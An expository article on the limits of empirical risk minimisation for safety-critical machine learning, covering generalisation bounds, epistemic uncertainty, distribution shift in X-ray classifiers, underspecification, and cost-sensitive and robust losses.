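# Alternatives to empirical risk minimisation for safety-critical learning under epistemic uncertainty

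## What empirical risk minimisation optimises, and what safety adds

Most machine-learning systems choose a model by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). From a set of candidate models, the learning algorithm picks the one with the lowest average error on past examples. From the 1960s onwards, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the conditions under which a low average error on past examples carries over to new ones. Those conditions are acceptable for a system that sorts post, but harder to accept when a wrong answer can injure somebody and nobody knows how closely future cases will resemble the training data. Engineers who build bridges and boilers have long used a notion of safety that covers this kind of uncertainty as well as accidents whose probability they can estimate. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies that notion to learning algorithms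 and concludes that ERM captures only part of it.

### The objective

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays and flags pneumonia. Each image is an input, $x$, and its correct label, $y$, is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. A model, or hypothesis, is a function $h$ that predicts a label for any input. The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of functions the algorithm can choose from, such as those given by every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The usual loss for predicting quantities is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

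Images and diagnoses turn up with certain frequencies, which a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$ describes. The risk of a model is its expected loss under that distribution:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

With the zero-one loss, risk is the probability of an error. A model's risk depends on the distribution over which it is measured, so the same model may well have a different risk at a hospital with older patients.

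Nobody can compute $R_P(h)$, because nobody knows $P$. The hospital does have $m$ past examples, so it uses their average loss, the empirical risk, as a substitute, and ERM selects the model $\hat h$ that makes this average smallest:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i), y_i), \qquad \hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} \hat R(h)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) was in use before it had that name. Vapnik (1999) points out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are both ERM with a particular choice of loss.

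### Why the training average can stand in for the risk

The justification starts from the law of large numbers. Fix one model before looking at any data. Its losses on $m$ independent examples are then independent draws of the same random quantity, and their average settles towards the expected value as $m$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality puts a rate on this. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|R_P(h) - \hat R(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

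With 10,000 examples, the chance that the average misses the true risk by 0.02 or more is below 0.0007.

ERM, however, chooses its model after seeing the data, and the model that does best on them probably owes some of its performance to luck. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the odds are better than even that at least one of them will get ten heads by chance. Mohri explains in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* that an inequality for one fixed model does not apply to the selected model, because the selection depends on the sample. The theory therefore needs a bound that holds for every model in $H$ at once, known as a uniform convergence bound.

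For a finite class the proof is short. The chance that at least one of $|H|$ models misses by $\varepsilon$ or more is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most $2|H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

$$R_P(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

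With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is $\sqrt{(\ln 1000 + \ln 40)/20000} \approx 0.023$. A model with 4% errors in training therefore has a true error rate of at most 6.3%, at 95% confidence. For a single model fixed in advance, the added term would be 0.014, so choosing among 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the bound.

The proof bounds the gap between a model's training average and its risk in both directions. The selected model's training average may be up to 0.023 below its risk, and the best model's may be up to 0.023 above, so ERM selects a model whose risk is within 0.046 of the lowest in the class.

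The term depends on class size only through a logarithm, so a million hypotheses would raise it to 0.030. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. A sharper bound applies when the selected model makes no training errors. *PAC Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, derives this bound as $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/m$, or about 0.001 with the same numbers.

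Even with the logarithm, the added term is large when the class is very large. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and with 10,000 examples the added term is about 33. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. Networks of that size often do well on new data anyway, for reasons this theorem does not cover.

### Trading fit against complexity

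Classes with real-valued weights are infinite, and for these Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count $|H|$ with a measure of flexibility, the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on $n$ features have a VC dimension of $n+1$. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the added term that appears in Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* is

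$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2m/d) + 1) - \ln\delta}{m}},$$

which for linear rules on ten features, with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, is about 0.098. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient for ERM to approach the best model in the class. No weaker condition would do.

When the sample is small relative to $d$, a model can overfit, which means it fits every training example but does badly on new ones. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation (SRM) to address this. The designer arranges the hypotheses in nested classes, from rigid to flexible, and finds the empirical risk minimiser in each. As the classes grow, the training average falls and the added term rises, so SRM chooses the minimiser with the smallest sum of the two. Practitioners usually get a similar effect by adding a complexity penalty to the training loss, such as weight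 decay, which penalises the squared size of a network's weights.

Vapnik's evidence came from handwritten and printed digits in a US postal database, with 9,709 examples for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. Two forms of SRM on the same architecture reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95%, and a version that fits its predictor to the neighbourhood of each input reached 3.3%. People get roughly 2.5% wrong. One percentage point on this test set is about twenty digits, so the order among the SRM variants means little, but all three improved on ERM, as the theory predicts. The training and test digits came from the same database, so the experiment did not test how the methods perform when conditions change.

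### What the bound assumes

The theorem holds for any distribution $P$, so learning theorists call it distribution-free. It is not a guarantee about every situation the model might meet.

The examples must be independent draws. Ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of ten patients, yet the formula counts them as ten independent examples. All the draws must also come from one fixed distribution, and that distribution must be the one the model meets in use. This assumption matters most for safety. The bound limits only $R_P(h)$, the risk under the distribution $P$ that produced the sample. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the images now follow a different distribution $Q$, the bound still holds for $P$ but places no limit on $R_Q(h)$. The right-hand side of the bound does not reflect the change, and its added term is still 0.023.

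Designers must also choose $H$ before they see the data. If they inspect the results and then think of further models to try, $|H|$ must include every model they might have tried. The loss must be bounded as well. The formula above is for losses between 0 and 1, and course notes from the University of Washington show that for a loss with a range of $c$, the added term grows by a factor of $c$. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a death has a loss of 1,000, the added term is about 23, far more than the loss from the ordinary mistakes that fill most of the training data. Vapnik notes that for losses with no upper limit, a bound of this type is impossible without further information about the losses or the distribution.

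Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only an average, and it can fail. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one training set in twenty can produce a model that violates the bound, and its users would have no sign of it.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or known too roughly to use. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) gives roulette as an example of risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. He thinks that clear cases of risk hardly exist outside textbooks, and that an engineer who treats the probabilities as known has chosen to simplify the problem.

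"Risk" can also mean expected loss, a related usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The two senses fit together because calculating an expected value requires probabilities. ERM falls under risk rather than uncertainty because it treats the data as a representative sample from a single distribution $P$, even though nobody knows $P$.

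Statisticians also classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even if we knew the distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, here mainly about which distribution or model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might put both at fifty-fifty, but only the uncertainty about the word, which means head, can be removed by checking a dictionary.

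In supervised learning, Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute aleatoric uncertainty to the non-deterministic link between input and label. For example, two patients with identical X-rays may differ in whether they have pneumonia. Epistemic uncertainty has two sources. The designers may have chosen the wrong kind of model, so that even the best model in $H$ is worse than the best possible predictor. ERM may also select a model that is worse than the best in $H$, because it has only a limited sample. The finite-class bound limits only the second shortfall. This scheme assumes a single $P$, so doubt about whether $P$ will hold next year is an additional source of uncertainty.

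The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the information available. A blood test may distinguish patients who look the same on an X-ray, in which case uncertainty that seemed to be pure chance is reducible. Whether uncertainty counts as reducible also depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023). *Machine Learning* (2025) reports that machine-learning researchers usually take reducible uncertainty to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. That definition is too narrow for safety, because a million more images from the old scanner would determine the parameters more precisely, but the hospital would still know no more about the new scanner.

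Some Bayesians doubt that the distinction matters for action. If a system must answer now, it should act on its best probabilities, whatever mixture of chance and ignorance lies behind them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions and reply that many decisions are not forced. A system can pass a case to a doctor, or someone can collect more data, and it then makes a great deal of difference whether more data would help. (Whether anyone can measure epistemic uncertainty reliably is a separate dispute.)

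### Safety in the engineering sense

Hansson uses a thought experiment to explain why engineers want more than low expected loss. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would plainly save more people elsewhere. Hansson holds that a good engineer keeps the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. He doubts that the analyst could solve this by including the probability of an error in the analysis, because it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for its own possible failure. This seems right for errors that nobody has imagined, but weaker for familiar kinds of error, whose past frequencies give at least a rough figure.

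Safety factors in structural mechanics protect against heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. They also protect against a wrong theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms and human error in the design. Niklas Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, argues more generally that a concept of safety limited to reducing risk cannot account for what engineers do.

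Varshney took his definition of safety from this work by Möller and colleagues, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) also uses it. It defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harm. The severity threshold excludes trivial errors, such as a streaming service picking the wrong compression level for a video. Above the threshold, safety requires reducing both the probability of harms that designers expect and the possibility of harms that they do not. ERM addresses the expected harms if its loss function measures harm, but it has no term for the unexpected ones.

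In the earlier of the two papers, Varshney sorts applications into two types. In medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, errors are serious, and designers often cannot be sure that the training data represent the people the system will judge. In choosing news stories for a web portal, errors do little harm and data are plentiful, so ERM is enough. He presents this pattern as an observation and admits there is no prior reason for severity and uncertainty to go together. Self-driving cars can break the pattern, because they can have vast amounts of data and still meet lethal situations that the data missed. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this problem for physical systems, which have too many possible outcomes for the training examples to cover.

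Both papers also borrow a classification of safety measures. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and grouped them under four strategies:

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard itself. An airship without hydrogen cannot burn the way a hydrogen airship can. In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest models that people can read and features that actually cause the outcome, so that designers can keep accidental patterns out.
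- Safety reserves add strength beyond the expected need, as when engineers build a bridge to carry twice its maximum load. The counterpart is a model whose risk stays close to the best achievable under every distribution that designers consider possible.
- Safe fail means that a breakdown leaves the system in a harmless state. A dead man's handle stops the train when the driver falls asleep. A classifier can decline to answer and hand the case to a person.
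- Procedural safeguards work outside the core design, like the warning notices posted around a machine. For learning systems the two papers propose interfaces that guide operators away from mistakes, and open code and data for outsiders to audit.

The definition sets two goals but does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. A method that guards against unfamiliar conditions often loses some accuracy in familiar ones.

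### The parts that designers can change

ERM minimises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$ over $h$ in $H$, and designers can change each part of that expression. They can choose a loss $\ell$ that penalises a missed pneumonia more than a false alarm. They can also replace the average. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) treats the mean as just one property of the distribution of losses, and a designer might prefer to minimise the mean of the largest 5% of losses. The sample represents a single distribution $P$, which a cautious designer can replace with a set of distributions or several known groups of patients. Designers can let $h$ report its uncertainty with an answer, or give no answer. They can also narrow $H$ by rejecting any model that fails a statistical test for harm. If a system acts on the world as well as predicting it, they can restrict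 the actions it may take.

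## What the guarantee leaves out under epistemic uncertainty

A bound on $R_P(h)$ applies to a model's average loss under the distribution $P$ that produced its training sample. Varshney and Alemzadeh point to four things that can still go wrong. The model may be used on data from a different distribution, or on inputs so rare that the training sample contained none. It may be used on so few cases that the long-run average is a poor guide to what happens to the people affected. The loss may also measure errors rather than the harm they cause.

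### A different distribution in use

When an X-ray classifier moves to another hospital, a loss of accuracy can be hard to notice. The classifier gives each image a score for each disease, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests two networks whose thresholds were set on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It uses AUROC, the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, to measure how well the scores rank patients. For one network, the average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. With the old threshold, however, that network caught only 0.8% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4%. Some rates improved, such as the other network's detection of atelectasis (partly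 collapsed lungs), which rose from 49.5% to 70.0% of cases. A hospital with its own labelled images could repair much of this by resetting the thresholds, but only if someone there suspected a problem.

A better architecture does not seem to solve the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several architectures across public X-ray collections. All of them did well on the collection their training data came from and poorly on the others, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the architecture.

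Designers who know how the distribution has changed can correct for it. Suppose the mix of inputs changes from density $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Weighting each training loss by $q(x)/p(x)$ then gives the risk under the new distribution $Q$:

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x), y)\right]$$

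Importance weighting uses data from one hospital to estimate a model's risk at another. Suppose 80% of patients at the old hospital are under 65, against 40% at the new one, and patients in the same age group are otherwise alike. Each younger patient's loss gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older patient's a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. A model that errs on 2% of younger and 10% of older patients has a risk of 3.6% at the old hospital and 6.8% at the new one, and the weighted average recovers the 6.8% from the old hospital's data. The estimate is less precise, since 1,000 examples with these weights give about the same precision as 500 unweighted ones. If the old hospital had treated nobody aged 65 or over, the weight for older patients would require dividing by zero and the method would fail.

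Varshney and Alemzadeh object that the distribution behind the samples may be unknowable, which rules out such corrections. They describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. Some employees had joined when IBM bought their company, under contracts that tied them to IBM for a fixed time. Those contract terms helped predict resignations in the historical data, but this relationship between input and label was going to change, so weighting the inputs would not have helped. The team discovered the problem because it had insisted on a model made of readable rules.

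### Inputs that the sample missed

Even a sample drawn from the right distribution can miss rare cases. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 shows a certain kind of implant. The chance that 1,000 independent examples include none is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, yet a hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year will see about 100 with the implant. It takes roughly 3,000 examples to bring the chance of missing the implant down to 5%, and one or two images of it may not teach the model much.

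The finite-class bound is too coarse to reveal the problem, because failing on every implant adds at most 0.001 to a model's risk, while the margin of error in the earlier example was 0.023.

Where there are no data, the model's answer comes from its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions its designers built into the hypothesis class and the training procedure. A linear rule extends its straight line into the empty region, while a decision tree repeats the answer from the neighbouring region. The two may fit the training data equally well and still disagree about the implants. In the IBM project, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. The team sent such cases to a person. A confident score would not have justified relying on the model instead, because Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a large distance from the decision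 boundary means little where no data determined the boundary.

One rare kind of input may be tolerable, but many rare kinds together can make up a substantial share of cases. If a thousand distinct situations each have probability 0.0001, together they make up 10% of all cases. A sample of 1,000 would miss any particular one about 90% of the time, so around 9% of the cases in use would be of a kind the model had never seen. A held-out test would include their effect in the average error but would not show which situations caused it. Surgical robots are in a somewhat similar position. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the robots' training data often come from expert surgeons performing elementary suturing tasks, which may not represent the range of actions in a real operation.

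### A handful of patients

Suppose a model has a true failure probability of 1% and a clinic uses it on ten patients. The chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$. If one occurs, the clinic's observed failure rate is at least 10%, which is at least ten times the true probability. When a model will be used on only a few patients, Varshney cares less about the average error than about the largest.

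This is the weakest of the four points, at least as an objection about epistemic uncertainty. If the 1% is correct, the clinic faces a known probability, which decision theorists call risk. A regulator overseeing a thousand such clinics would expect about a hundred failures among 10,000 patients and could reasonably judge the model by its average. The point is stronger when nobody knows which patients will come. All ten may be elderly or have the implant that was missing from the sample, and their failure probability may then be far above 1%. Varshney's proposal to guard against the worst case also covers this second problem.

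### Errors and harms

The usual loss depends only on the prediction and the label, so it is the same for a missed pneumonia in a healthy student as in a frail patient who may die of it. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that a loss reflecting harm to people may have to depend on the input $x$ as well.

People may also disagree about which errors are harmful. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on a system to approve loans for solar panels in rural India. Applicants want approval whether or not they can repay, while lenders want to approve only those likely to repay. Including applicants' surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste in that region, raised the classifier's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair. ERM with an ordinary loss would keep the surnames. Dropping them does not guarantee fairness, because other inputs may be correlated with them.

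### Why a complexity penalty does not help

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) adds a penalty for complexity, so one might hope that it would produce more cautious models. To see what it controls, write $\text{pen}(m, d)$ for the penalty with $m$ examples and a class of complexity $d$. With high probability,

$$R_Q(h) \le \hat R(h) + \text{pen}(m, d) + \big[R_Q(h) - R_P(h)\big].$$

SRM minimises the sum of the training average and the penalty. It does not measure the term in brackets, which is the expected loss added by the change from $P$ to $Q$. As the sample grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, but the term in brackets does not change. For a loss between 0 and 1, this term can be as large as the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If every image from the new scanner carries a mark that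 no old image had, that distance is 1, and the inequality does not rule out any expected loss between 0 and 1.

A simpler model sometimes performs better under new conditions, but a complexity penalty does not guarantee this. For example, if the intensive-care ward prints a logo in the corner of its X-rays, a rule that detects the logo is simpler than one that analyses the lungs, so the penalty favours the logo rule.

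The other gaps remain. In a region with no data, the penalty helps determine which model is chosen, usually a smoother one, without any evidence that the smoother model is right. The penalty is the same whether the clinic has ten patients or ten million, and it takes the loss function as given.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

ERM can also fail when the data and the hypothesis class do contain a good answer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. An arbitrary factor, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determines which model the designers get. The paper looks for this problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing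 and patient records.

When a learning problem is underspecified, training runs of identical code can have different faults. This differs from cases where a bad rule lowers the error on the data. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around lesions that they judge cancerous, so a network has to use the ink to reach the lowest error on such photographs, and every training run would probably have the same fault.

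This can happen without a neural network, as in a standard model of an epidemic. In the model, infected people transmit the disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

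They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the spread was only about twice that on the ordinary photographs, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the type of shift.

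Medical models had the same weakness. The performance of ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. The researchers also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes flipped some decisions in each of two copies that differed only in their random seed, but most of the flipped decisions were not the same in both copies.

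In a more recent test on speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*) adapted one model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest. All six runs started from the same released weights, which should have reduced the differences. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a smaller test on a model four times the size found the same pattern.

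Collecting more varied data partly helps. At 460 hours, changing the random seed affected measures of fairness between groups of speakers more than a deliberate design change did in 23 of 30 comparisons. After Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied recordings, this was true in only 6 of 30. Volume alone did not help, as going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the spread by a factor of 1.37. Variety seems to help more than volume, but their direct comparison of the two was too small to settle it.

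D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging the copies, another popular idea, is not guaranteed to beat a careful choice of one model, because some of the copies generalise poorly. They would rather add requirements that separate the good models from the bad. In a preliminary result, the kidney model did just as well on ordinary test data when they retrained it without timestamps. This makes sense, because when many models tie on accuracy, a further requirement can be added without losing accuracy. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) suggests sending a patient to human review when equally good medical models disagree, although it does not measure whether patients end up better off.

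*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a theorem in ERM's favour, that near-optimal models stay near-optimal if the shift is small enough. It measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the old probabilities to the new. If this is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, a model within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best risk before the shift is within $\varepsilon$ of the best afterwards. To guarantee that a model within 5 percentage points of the best stays within 10, the theorem therefore requires a divergence of at most 0.00125. The change in patients' ages in the importance-weighting example has a divergence of about 0.33, more than 250 times that limit. The theorem also compares the model only with the best model after the shift, which may itself be bad.

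### The record of ERM under shift

Defenders of ERM can point out that on many benchmarks that test models on shifted data, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Plain ERM also often beats methods designed for robustness. If shifts usually follow this pattern, designers could just keep lowering the average error.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* accepts the pattern but attributes it to flaws in the benchmarks. They are supposed to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere, yet many of them leave out the shifts that would make those correlations harmful.

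Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over very different examples often produces the pattern. Their search method finds coherent subsets of the shifted data where the pattern fails. According to MIT EECS's article on the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. A search for such subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone would prove little, but one that large is harder to dismiss. The 75% figure is the upper end of the results, though, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often such a reversal will happen.

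### One probability distribution for everything

A Bayesian can reject the whole distinction between risk and uncertainty. If designers do not know which distribution the model will meet, they should give each candidate $Q$ a probability, $\pi(Q)$, and minimise the expected risk. Because risk is itself an average, this amounts to minimising the risk under a single blended distribution:

$$\int R_Q(h)\,d\pi(Q) = R_{\bar Q}(h), \qquad \bar Q = \int Q\,d\pi(Q)$$

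Varshney mentions that some decision theorists hold such a view, and keeps the distinction anyway.

The choice between two models can depend on how likely a change of scanner is. For example, model A might have a risk of 2% with the old scanner and 40% with a new one, while model B might have risks of 5% and 8%. If the probability of a change is $p$, the expected risks are $2 + 38p$ and $5 + 3p$ per cent, so B is better when $p$ exceeds about 8.6%. An engineer who puts the probability at 5% will choose A, a colleague who puts it at 12% will choose B, and they cannot settle the disagreement with any number of images from the old scanner.

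A Bayesian would reply that anyone who wants the lower expected risk and picks A is implicitly assuming that $p$ is below 8.6%. That seems correct, but it does not tell the engineers how to estimate $p$, and a small disagreement about its value can reverse the decision. The blend also leaves out any distribution that nobody thought of, as does a method that guards against a fixed list of distributions.

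### Consequential applications and large-scale ones

Varshney thinks designers need to worry about these omissions only in consequential applications, such as diagnosis and lending, which he calls Type A. A web portal that chooses news stories is Type B, his term for low-stakes applications at large scale. It can learn from billions of clicks and test new versions on its own visitors. Its training data come from the distribution it will face in use and are plentiful enough to cover the rarer regions, and its owner cares about average performance.

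Speech transcription, one of his Type B examples, fits that category less well than it did in 2016. In experiments by Ginjala and colleagues, changing only the seed moved the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group in their comparison by ethnicity, by 4.68 percentage points. The stakes also vary by use, since an error that is a nuisance in a video caption could be dangerous in a medical record.

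Language models are a harder case, because their use can be both large-scale and consequential. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries would miss this 99.9% of the time. Ten million queries would produce about ten dangerous answers, even without distribution shift.

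Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to forecast such failures. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if a single try doesn't produce it, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. If users invent new kinds, the distribution is again unknown.

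A large scale gives a good estimate of the average, which is enough when each error does little harm, but it does not make a system Type B. When a single failure can kill, rare cases matter however good the average is. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a car in autopilot mode that failed to brake for a white truck under a bright sky, causing the first known fatality in over 130 million miles.

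## Changing the loss: costs of harm, wrong labels and perturbed inputs

The loss on a single example is the simplest part of the ERM objective to change. The zero-one loss counts a missed pneumonia the same as a false alarm, although a miss can kill the patient and a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

### Unequal costs

Let a false alarm cost $c_F$ and a miss cost $c_M$, with no cost for a right answer, and let $p$ be the probability that a patient has pneumonia given the X-ray. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and clearing the patient has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is therefore at least as good when $(1-p)\,c_F \le p\,c_M$, which rearranges to

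$$p \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in which correct predictions can also have costs. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of pneumonia, and that a missed case costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. A 50% threshold clears all the patients and misses about 100 cases, which costs about 2,000. The 4.8% threshold flags them all and raises about 900 false alarms, which costs about 900. Software often uses 50% by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this is most likely not the best choice.

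Designers can also put the costs into training by multiplying the loss on every sick patient by 20. Elkan proves that this reweighting moves a 50% threshold to 1/21. But he recommends training on the unweighted data and applying the threshold afterwards, because reweighting has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. His approach also lets the hospital revise its costs without retraining. Reweighting may help if the hypothesis class is too simple to give accurate probabilities everywhere, because it gives sick patients more influence on the fit.

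A threshold of 4.8% works only if the model's small probabilities are accurate, and they can become wrong when the model is used somewhere new. Elkan gives a formula for one such change, where the disease becomes more common but sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before. To get a patient's new odds of disease, the formula multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If prevalence rises from 5% to 10%, a patient whose probability was 3% now has one of about 6.1% and should be flagged, but a hospital that kept the old probabilities would send this patient home.

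Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment of $x$ dollars gains the bank \$20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it \$20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank $x$ dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns it $0.02x$. By the same comparison, the bank should refuse a \$10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a \$1,000 payment when it exceeds about 3.8%. The threshold would be lower for a frail patient than for a healthy student for the same reason.

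Somebody has to choose the costs, because the data do not determine them. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public accepts far more deaths from motor vehicles than from commercial aircraft. Even the right costs do not protect the hospital against a new scanner or an implant that was absent from the sample.

### Wrong labels and outliers

Multiplying the loss on sick patients by 20 also multiplies the influence of every healthy patient wrongly recorded as sick. Statisticians have long worried that a few bad records can dominate a fit, so they designed losses that limit how much one example can affect the model.

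Suppose a model predicts patients' weights, and let $e = y - h(x)$ be its error. The squared loss $e^2/2$ pulls the prediction towards the recorded value with a force, or gradient, of size $|e|$. Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\ell_t(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e| \le t \\ t\,(|e| - t/2) & \text{if } |e| > t \end{cases}$$

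The gradient of Huber loss stops growing once the error reaches $t$. If a nurse types 700 kg instead of 70, the error is about 630, and under squared loss this record contributes as much gradient as 126 patients whose errors are 5 kg. Under Huber loss with $t = 10$, it contributes as much as two. If the other 99 of 100 patients average 70 kg and none is far from that figure, the typing error moves the best single prediction by 6.3 kg under squared loss and by about 0.1 kg under Huber loss. Huber loss protects only against mistakes in $y$. In a linear model, the gradient on the weights is the capped error multiplied by the input, so an absurd value of $x$ can still distort the fit.

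Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, which has no upper limit. Here $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The mean absolute error (MAE) is an alternative that equals $2 - 2p_y$ for a classifier and cannot exceed 2. A neural network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the recorded label's score has size $1-p_y$ under cross-entropy and $2p_y(1-p_y)$ under MAE.

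| Probability given to the recorded label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

When the model assigns a label a probability near zero, MAE reduces that label's influence on training by a factor of 50. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes losses whose gradient falls to zero or changes sign for examples that are probably mislabelled.

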